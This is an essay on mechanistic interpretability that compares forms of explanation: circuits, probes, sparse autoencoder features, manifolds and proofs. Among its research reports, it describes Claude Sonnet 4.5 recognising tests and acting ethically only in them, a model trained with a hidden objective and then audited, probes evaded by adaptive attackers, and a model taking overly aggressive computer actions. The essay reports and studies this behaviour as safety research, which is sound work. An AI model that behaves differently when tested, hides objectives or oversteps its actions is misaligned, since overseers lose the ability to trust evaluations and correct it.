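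Philosophers of mechanism commonly describe a system at several levels. In an example from Carl Craver, a mouse finds its way through a maze, its hippocampus forms a map, neurons in the hippocampus strengthen their connections, and receptors on those neurons open. Each level helps explain the one above it. Someone developing a drug for memory loss needs to know about the receptors, but the map is more useful for predicting which way the mouse will turn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the parts in a mechanistic explanation can be higher-level entities like the map. They add that general laws can help unify the lower-level details, so explanations at different levels can be compatible.

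### Judging every form by the same virtues

Even if no form suits everyone, researchers could still judge all forms by the same standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose such standards in their Explanatory Virtues Framework. They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, as opposed to one that researchers merely happen to like. Their list combines four accounts of explanation:

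- On the *Bayesian* account, a good explanation was plausible beforehand, makes the evidence probable and gives definite predictions.
- Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, looked for accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on evidence that nobody had when they proposed the explanation.
- The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations that are falsifiable and hard to vary.
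- On the *nomological* account, which comes from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, a good explanation appeals to general laws.

The framework gives most of the virtues a mathematical definition. For example, *co-explanation* measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than one at a time. For observations x₁ to xₙ and an explanation E, it is

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

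Suppose that, under explanation E, a network has an even chance of answering each of two questions correctly, but uses one mechanism for both, so it gets both right or both wrong. The probability that both are right is then 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the two answers were treated as independent. The ratio is 2, so the explanation's score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change to it would raise

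log P(x | E) − k(E)

where x is all the evidence and k measures the explanation's complexity. For instance, adding an exception to a rule might make the evidence 3 bits more probable but take 10 bits to state. The score would drop by 7, so the exception isn't worth adding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the three highest virtues of an explanation. Simplicity has several competing measures: the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. In a sparse autoencoder, naming one active feature takes 10 bits if the dictionary has 1,024 features and 20 bits if it has about a million. One feature from the large dictionary is simpler than two from the small one if we count active features, but about equally simple if we count bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report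 that switching to bits reduced unwanted splitting of features and gave researchers a principled way to choose a dictionary's size.

They then compared four methods: clustering similar activations, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs. Circuits are accurate and falsifiable, but researchers usually study each circuit separately, and no general law predicts which circuits a network will contain. Explanations from sparse autoencoders can be too easy to vary, because a researcher can keep adding features, some of which hardly affect the network's output. Compact proofs do best overall, largely because they test accuracy and simplicity together.

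The comparison is a little unfair because compact proofs only evaluate explanations, so someone first has to find the mechanism by another method. The framework therefore favours a circuit or an algorithm with a proof, which is a combination of forms.

The virtues of an explanation can also conflict. A more accurate explanation is often less simple, a complete circuit may not be minimal, and a tighter bound usually needs a longer proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations that can't be improved on one virtue without getting worse on another. Several explanations can meet that standard, and the framework doesn't determine how much accuracy a given amount of simplicity is worth. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe would give up a lot of simplicity for accuracy, while a scientist looking for a general principle might do the opposite. Shared standards make these choices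 easier to compare.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, researchers at two leading AI companies published opposing views of how much understanding the field should aim for. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues said their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. Most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Nor do networks designed to be interpretable seem to be getting cheap enough to use for the most capable models.

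The team now measures its progress with *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for goals on future ones. For example, someone who wants future models to behave the same way in tests as in real use could try to stop a current model from acting differently when it recognises a test. The team tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develops complex ones only if those fail. Nanda made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

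A proxy task can also test understanding. If one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. But proxies can mislead. A lie detector that works only when a model's output explicitly states that it should lie would do well on tests containing such statements but miss strategic deception.

Under this approach, any form of explanation, whether a direction, a sentence or a graph, is good if it helps with the task. Nanda and colleagues would judge complete reverse-engineering by its practical results too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this pragmatism but warns that tests of usefulness can also give spurious results if researchers don't compare them with random networks or estimate the uncertainty.

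Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on sparse networks, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a few bits of information, and the overall picture may be confusing. A debugger shows the program's internal state, so an engineer can discover several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on very different future models.

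He thinks ambitious research can measure its progress too. One test is to replace a network's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, then check whether the network still performs well. Another is to apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement.

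Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and that circuit doesn't explain any neurons. In sparse networks, about half a dozen channels and neurons can account for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* also reports that larger and sparser networks were both more capable and easier to explain. The comparison of circuit sizes favours the newer work, though, because Wang and colleagues studied an existing network while OpenAI trained new ones to be interpretable. Gao acknowledges the problem but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

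A commenter on Gao's post questioned what "full understanding" could mean, because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Looking up the relevant detail for each question doesn't solve this, since a hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make the answer wrong. Researchers could settle for good heuristic arguments, but self-repair makes those difficult in practice too, and at that point the ambitious approach looks similar to the pragmatic one. The commenter still supports most of the ambitious projects, and Google DeepMind describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several. The two sides therefore disagree less about which experiments are worth running than about how much effort each deserves.

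Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagree about whether partial understanding will continue to work. One argued that pragmatic methods tend to find a signal of bad behaviour and optimise against it, which encourages models to hide the signal, whereas a fuller explanation might let developers correct the cause. A critic pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Choosing research by its expected impact could therefore steer people away from important discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements.

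*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later blog post, makes a related objection. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but pragmatists judge this work against methods that don't require that effort. Projects then continue because they beat a benchmark, whether or not they produce any understanding.

Experiments on current models can't settle what will work on future ones. Gao more or less concedes that less ambitious work has more immediate value for current models, since he starts by asking why anyone should seek understanding if that is so. His argument is about what happens when simple methods fail.

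Both sides have continued with their own approach. In January 2026, Google DeepMind described probes it had developed for use in its Gemini models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) then studied a language model that refines a passage repeatedly instead of writing it one token at a time. The study, with Nanda as main adviser, combined interventions and visualisations with tests of how easily an overseer could monitor the model. On Gao's side, Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* page lists a February 2026 release of OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations and discusses how to choose between them.

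### Which forms have been useful in practice

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how little explanation a useful result can require. The company's usual tests found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. In fact the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in them. Jack Lindsey's team responded with a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual method is to take the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, h₁ and h₂, and subtract a multiple of it:

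v = h₁ − h₂

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. With a vector for recognising tests subtracted, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The useful explanation was one direction with a short label, which the researchers tested by intervention without needing to know how the model recognises a test. But an intervention can have side effects, so it's hard to be sure that the misbehaviour appeared because the model no longer recognised the test. The 8% figure is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

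Sparse autoencoders have mostly disappointed on detection tasks. Contrary to its expectations, Google DeepMind found that a classifier based on a few readable features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including versions with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders. One likely reason is that a probe can use all the information in the activations, while an autoencoder loses some when it translates them into features.

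Google DeepMind's researchers found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things they had not thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person. When they already knew what they were looking for, building a dataset of examples worked better. They regret spending much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error, because that work taught them little about what the autoencoders were good for.

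Probes have since gone into a commercial product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them adds very little cost. The simplest version averages a score over all n tokens of a prompt:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is a list of learned weights. Averaging works badly on long prompts. Suppose one token in 1,000 scores 10 and the others score −0.1. The average is about −0.09, so a probe that flags positive scores misses the attack.

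One of the new designs, called MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token instead:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ ( vₕ · yⱼ )

where yⱼ is the result of passing xⱼ through a small network, and each vₕ is a separate list of learned weights. With only one such list and the same token scores, the result is 10, and the probe catches the attack.

The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it classified the prompts itself, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two did better still, although the uncertainty was large. The combination used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and Flash's for the remaining 8% of prompts. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. However, these techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

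A probe explains very little, but it was enough for this task. Gao would expect a deeper explanation to help against attackers who adapt, but nobody has shown that it does.

Readable explanations play a larger role in audits. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. This is good evidence that auditors benefit from more access, but it doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from sparse autoencoder features rather than the training data.

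Forming a hypothesis and testing it are easier to separate in Anthropic's 2026 work on Opus 4.6. For both the rigged calculator and the answers in Russian, researchers drew a hypothesis from text descriptions of activations and tested it with other evidence.

### Four people with the same network

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or block payments, and four people want it explained for different reasons. An engineer has noticed it wrongly blocks payments in one currency. An auditor suspects it has a hidden bias towards a particular company. A risk analyst fears it will one day approve a payment large enough to ruin the bank. A scientist wants to know whether it uses signs of fraud that human investigators have missed.

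| User | What they must ask | Forms that can answer | Forms that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which part causes the error, and what else will change if I alter it? | A circuit or matched algorithm, tested by intervention | A probe, which doesn't show what the network uses; an estimated error rate, which doesn't locate the fault |
| Auditor | Does the network have an aim that its good record conceals? | Features and text descriptions to suggest an aim, then interventions to test it | The network's own account of its reasons; a proof, unless someone can define the aim exactly |
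| Risk analyst | How often will the network approve a ruinous payment, including in situations nobody has tested? | A proof, for a small network; a mechanistic estimate, if the methods come to work on trained networks | Circuits, sentences and probes, which don't give a rate |
| Scientist | What rule has the network learned, and does it hold outside this network? | A readable algorithm, or features that people can check against new cases | An explanation that only a computer can read; a bound on accuracy alone |

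The engineer has the easiest task because the error is visible and a repair is quick to test. A partial circuit may be enough if the engineer also checks for a second mechanism that produces the same error. A proof could then confirm the repair on a fixed list of payments.

The auditor doesn't know what to look for, so an explanation has to help with finding possibilities as well as testing them. Text is best for finding them but weak for testing them. An auditor who finds no suspicious description still can't rule out the aim, because it may be inactive on the payments the auditor examined.

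The risk analyst needs a limit on the failure rate that ordinary testing can't provide. If a network fails with probability p on each payment, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so even 3 billion tests without a failure would only support a limit of about one failure in a billion payments. That limit would apply only if future payments resemble the tested ones. A circuit might reveal one way for the network to fail, but doesn't show how likely that failure is or whether there are others.

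The scientist can tolerate more error than the others. Investigators may learn more from a simple rule that is right 90% of the time than from an exact account a million lines long. The final test of the rule is on real payments rather than on the network, because the network may have learned a coincidence in its training data.

No form answers all four questions. A matched algorithm comes closest. The engineer and the scientist could use it directly, the auditor could test suspicions against it, and the risk analyst could start from it to build a proof or an estimate. But researchers have found such algorithms mostly for small networks and narrow tasks.

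### Translating one form into another

One form of explanation could still serve everyone indirectly if people could translate it into whatever each user needed. With unlimited computing power this is in a sense always possible, because anyone could start again from the weights, which determine every fact about the network's behaviour. A translation is useful only if it takes much less work than starting again from the weights.

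The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers is a good test because researchers have explained it in several forms. In words, its attention head attends to larger numbers and copies them. A program could express the same idea in a single instruction to return the maximum. Gross and colleagues used the mechanism to write proofs, and Gabriel Wu used it to make a heuristic estimate.

Most of these steps needed information that isn't in the sentence, such as how quickly attention grows with the size of a number and how much the leftover part of the attention scores can matter. Gross and colleagues had to go back to the weights for those facts. It is easier to go from the proof to the sentence, because someone who understands the proof can write the sentence, but the sentence doesn't provide a guarantee.

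Other translations have the same problem. A researcher can read most of a circuit off an algorithm that is mapped to the network's activations, because the map identifies the parts that matter. But a circuit doesn't determine an algorithm; Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations for a typical circuit in a tiny network. A proof provides a bound, which can be a poor estimate, and turning a heuristic estimate into a proof requires arguments to replace its assumptions of independence. ARC's explanations, which are meant for computers to use, may have no human-readable translation except a summary that leaves out most of what makes the estimate accurate.

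The best candidate for a common source is therefore an algorithm, a map from the algorithm to the network, and a record of how far the network departs from the algorithm. People could use these to write a description, draw a circuit, or begin a proof. The risk analyst needs the record of departures, but most published circuits and algorithms lack one or give only an average error.

There may also be no single algorithm to start from. A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether people might be able to divide all the relevant data into small regions and explain the network mechanistically in each, but find no explanation that covers them all. An engineer fixing a fault in one region would need only the explanation for that region, but the risk analyst would need an explanation for every region and a reason to believe that the regions cover all the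 relevant data.

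## Which forms are likely to last

Researchers have changed their preferred unit of explanation several times, usually because someone found that the old unit did not match how networks work. So far, when networks are retrained, broad descriptions of an algorithm or a region of activation space have held up better than lists of the particular parts involved.

### From neurons to curves

Early studies of image classifiers looked for single neurons that matched visual concepts, and found many. But neurons often responded to several unrelated things, and in 2018 Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to look beyond single neurons. Even an important neuron reveals little about a computation until researchers know which other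 components it interacts with, so they turned to circuits.

The heads and neurons in circuits turned out to have several roles too. In 2023, researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract readable features from a small model with 512 neurons, and features became the favoured unit. According to a history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, enthusiasm for them had faded by 2024–25. Different teams produced different sets of features for the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

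The latest change followed the discovery that some features are parts of a larger structure. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A dictionary can list a feature for each day without showing the circle, so some researchers now treat the whole shape as the unit of explanation. Researchers still use the older units, sometimes in combination, as in attribution graphs.

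### What a stable form would look like

A form of explanation has stabilised if different teams studying the same network reach the same explanation, the explanation still holds after developers retrain or enlarge the network, and other researchers can build on it.

Vague explanations pass these tests too easily. "The model picks the right name" is true of every model that can do Wang and colleagues' name-completion task, but it doesn't explain how any of them does it. A stable explanation is useful only if it is specific enough for an experiment to contradict it.

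### Algorithms that outlast their parts

The best evidence that an explanation can still hold after further training comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the models in earlier studies of this kind.

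The heads responsible for a task kept changing. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" until late in training, when a head in a later layer took over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues first established that the fully trained model completes names in three steps, broadly as GPT-2 small does. For each step, they compared the effect of disabling the heads assigned to it with the effect of disabling all the components that could have contributed. For instance, if disabling the assigned heads lowers the model's score by 3 and disabling all those components lowers it by 4, the assigned heads account for 75% of the step.

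These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable after the circuit first formed, even when individual heads changed roles, and were also high in the larger models. But with a share of 50%, other mechanisms could also contribute, and this test was not designed to find them. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, so someone who knows the algorithm in a small model still has to look for the heads that carry it out in a bigger one.

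All the Pythia models have the same basic design and training data, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, might give different results. Sun and Toneva's comparison also suggests that Pythia and GPT-2 models mostly complete names differently. One known difference is that heads that lower the score of repeated words reduce the score of the right name in GPT-2 but of the wrong name in Pythia. The algorithm therefore seems to stay the same across sizes of one kind of model, but not necessarily across different kinds.

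The name-completion circuit also passes the third test, since many later studies have built on it. But much of the evidence for stable algorithms therefore comes from a single type of sentence.

### Features that change and regions that recur

Dictionary features do worse when researchers repeat the training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only each autoencoder's random starting values.

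They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. For each feature in one autoencoder, they then calculated

p = (number of other autoencoders with a matching feature) / 95

On average, p was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

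The reconstruction of activations and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Removing unstable features hardly affected either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them because they were active less often. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

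Together, the unstable features occupied similar regions of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Suppose a network uses a plane to represent something. One autoencoder might cover the plane with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets describe the same plane, but none of their features match, because the closest pairs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

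Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared region is enough to make features unstable, though some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

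The shared region in GPT-2 was also large. By one measure, the unstable features filled about 60% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Knowing a region that large only slightly narrows down what the network represents.

More training didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder mattered more. One trained with the basic penalty on feature activations had almost no unstable features, but it accounted for only 83% of the variance in activations. The study's main type, which keeps the 64 strongest features for each token, accounted for 89%.

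A more promising approach was to collect features from several runs and build a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Researchers could therefore report only features that recur, but they would have to train several autoencoders.

### Curved representations

If a concept lies along a curve, there may be no correct set of separate features for it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make this argument and suggest that it explains much of the instability. They write the activations x as a sum of points on a few low-dimensional shapes:

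x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where each m is a position on one shape, such as a particular day on a circle of days, and f places that shape in activation space. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this becomes the usual picture of features as directions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found smooth arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved the model's activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the arrangement.

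A curve also helps explain why pushing activations along one feature can give poor results. If the seven days of the week lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, days three apart are almost opposite each other. The midpoint of a straight line between them is only about 0.22 from the centre, far from any of the days.

An autoencoder can represent a curve with a few features that together span the space containing it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two. They recovered some curves by looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, but they warn that features with mixed roles make this method unreliable. Such shapes are usually called manifolds, though they note that it is still unclear whether real representations meet the mathematical definition.

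The most detailed case is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. Suppose a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, so the model has to start a new line.

The model tracks the number of characters so far, and its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, with one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. A linear probe can still predict the count, accounting for 98.5% of the variation, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

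Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's position on the curve with the average for a different count, and its decision about the line break changed accordingly. They also found that attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a second curve, for the line's width, when the count and the width differ by a certain offset. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how much room is left on the line.

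The geometric account is simpler than a graph with many separate features and connections, but the researchers started from such a graph to find it. They had earlier made little progress using only probes and patching. Features may therefore last as a way of finding shapes, even if they are not the final unit of explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues say the method takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for quantities people already know how to measure, such as a count. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also concludes that straight directions are often inadequate, but its tests cover only numerical settings. It is not obvious what curve to look for with loyalty or deception.

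Averages can also make a representation look tidier than it is. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that the averages for each value can lie on a smooth curve even if individual tokens are scattered or fall into separate clusters. In the line-breaking study, probes for the character count were typically off by about 5 characters, so individual tokens do not all lie exactly at the average for their count.

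### The parallel with neuroscience

Neuroscientists changed their units of explanation in a similar order. They first explained object recognition by single cells that respond to particular things, such as faces. Later they studied the information that many cells carry together, and then how the activity of whole populations changes over time.

Hu and colleagues argue that progress came from splitting "how does the brain recognise objects?" into separate questions about what the brain represents, how it organises that information, how it transforms it, and how the result guides behaviour. Each question needed its own kind of description and evidence. If the same is true of networks, several forms of explanation are likely to last, each tied to a particular question.

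The paper proposes five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms:

1. Treat the explanatory object, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Distinguish knowing what each part does from knowing how the parts depend on one another.
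5. Check what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the explanatory object.

A further warning applies to all five, which is that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

The first principle is that researchers should test their chosen unit against the levels above and below it. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists excluded every cell that was individually selective for certain details of a task and could still decode those details from the remaining cells, so the information did not depend on the selective cells alone. Likewise, someone who finds a feature for line length should check whether it is part of a curve, and someone who finds a curve should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

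Astral Codex Ten describes an example of the third principle from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. When the model took overly aggressive actions on a computer, features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been contributing to thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The intervention showed that the features affected the behavior, and also that the obvious guess, that blocking them would make the model safer, was wrong.

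For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When scientists briefly silenced one side of a brain region, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

### Where the parallel breaks down

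Networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers have complete access to them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers also know the exact rule by which training changes the weights. They can copy a network, retrain it from a new starting point, or compare it with one whose weights are random, whereas they can't raise the same animal more than once.

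This makes the fifth principle far more practical for networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran their autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Neuroscientists have no equivalent control. Descriptions in neuroscience may also vary partly because of its instruments, since recording a few cells encourages different theories from scanning a whole brain. To that extent, the history of neuroscience is weak evidence that networks will need as many kinds of description.

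Still, interpretability researchers repeated the same sequence despite having complete access. They too began with selective units, then found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle in deep learning is complexity, not a lack of access. I think this is the strongest part of the parallel, because choosing a unit was still difficult after the measurement problem had been removed.

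Developers can also redesign a network to suit an explanation, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse weights. A form of explanation could therefore last because people build networks to fit it, an option that researchers who study brains don't have.

### A theory of training

Currently, the tool often determines the unit. A sparse autoencoder describes activations as a sum of directions because it can give no other kind of description. A theory that predicted which structures training produces would give researchers an independent reason to prefer one unit over another.

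Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging, and call it *learning mechanics*. It could show when common assumptions hold, for example that features are directions, that only a few features are active at once, and that each mechanism occupies a limited part of the network. It might also explain why a mechanism forms, just as evolution explains the structures that biologists find.

In some cases, theory already explains a specific shape inside a network. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found that, late in the training of an image classifier, the last layer's activations for each class cluster tightly around their average. The averages are equally far from one another, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle. Later work proved that this arrangement is optimal for a standard training objective with a small penalty on large weights.

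Karkada et al. trace the shapes of representations in language models to regularities in the training data, and both Bhalla et al. and Simon et al. cite this work. In text, for example, Monday relates to Tuesday much as Tuesday relates to Wednesday, and Sunday leads back to Monday, so a circle fits the days of the week well.

Evidence suggests that networks with different starting weights, architectures or even types of data often learn similar representations. If data is the main cause of this similarity, explanations based on the structure of data should last longer than explanations based on particular heads or neurons. But how similar two networks look depends heavily on the measure used, and nobody yet knows how widely the finding holds.

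Simon and colleagues expect researchers to answer ten open questions within about a decade, including how to define a feature mathematically, but they expect a theory of large language models to take a long time. They also accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to explain on its own what a network's features mean. It mainly predicts broad averages, so even a successful theory might explain why a circular representation forms without identifying the mechanism behind a particular model's hidden objective.

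### AI systems as interpreters

Language models already label features, answer questions about activations and help with audits. If they take over more of the work, human readability will matter less, and forms of explanation that are now too long or laborious could become practical. ARC's machine-readable explanations are the extreme case. Geometric explanations could benefit sooner, because one of their main drawbacks is how much of researchers' time they take.

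Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic explanations of features from the random GPT-2 could still score well, although most of the features did not reappear in other runs. An automated interpreter that writes thousands of such explanations could produce a large catalogue of things the network never learned. But GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy, from the explanation alone, whether a feature was stable, so AI systems may be able to help with the checking too.

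Astral Codex Ten points out that a model trained to describe activations can't explain how it reached its description. Developers who rely on such a model replace part of the problem of understanding the first network with the problem of trusting a second. If the second is a copy of the first, they have reason to doubt its answer about whether the first is plotting against them, because the copy might be plotting too.

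Simon and colleagues give three reasons to develop a theory, in reply to people who see little point because they expect AI to understand itself before humans do. The first is that theory is already useful. The second is that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI working alone, though this is a prediction and their paper offers little direct evidence for it. The third is that, whoever makes the discoveries, people will need some explanations they can understand unless they are willing to let AI systems police themselves. They would not need to follow every step, but they would at least have to understand what an explanation predicts and how to test it.
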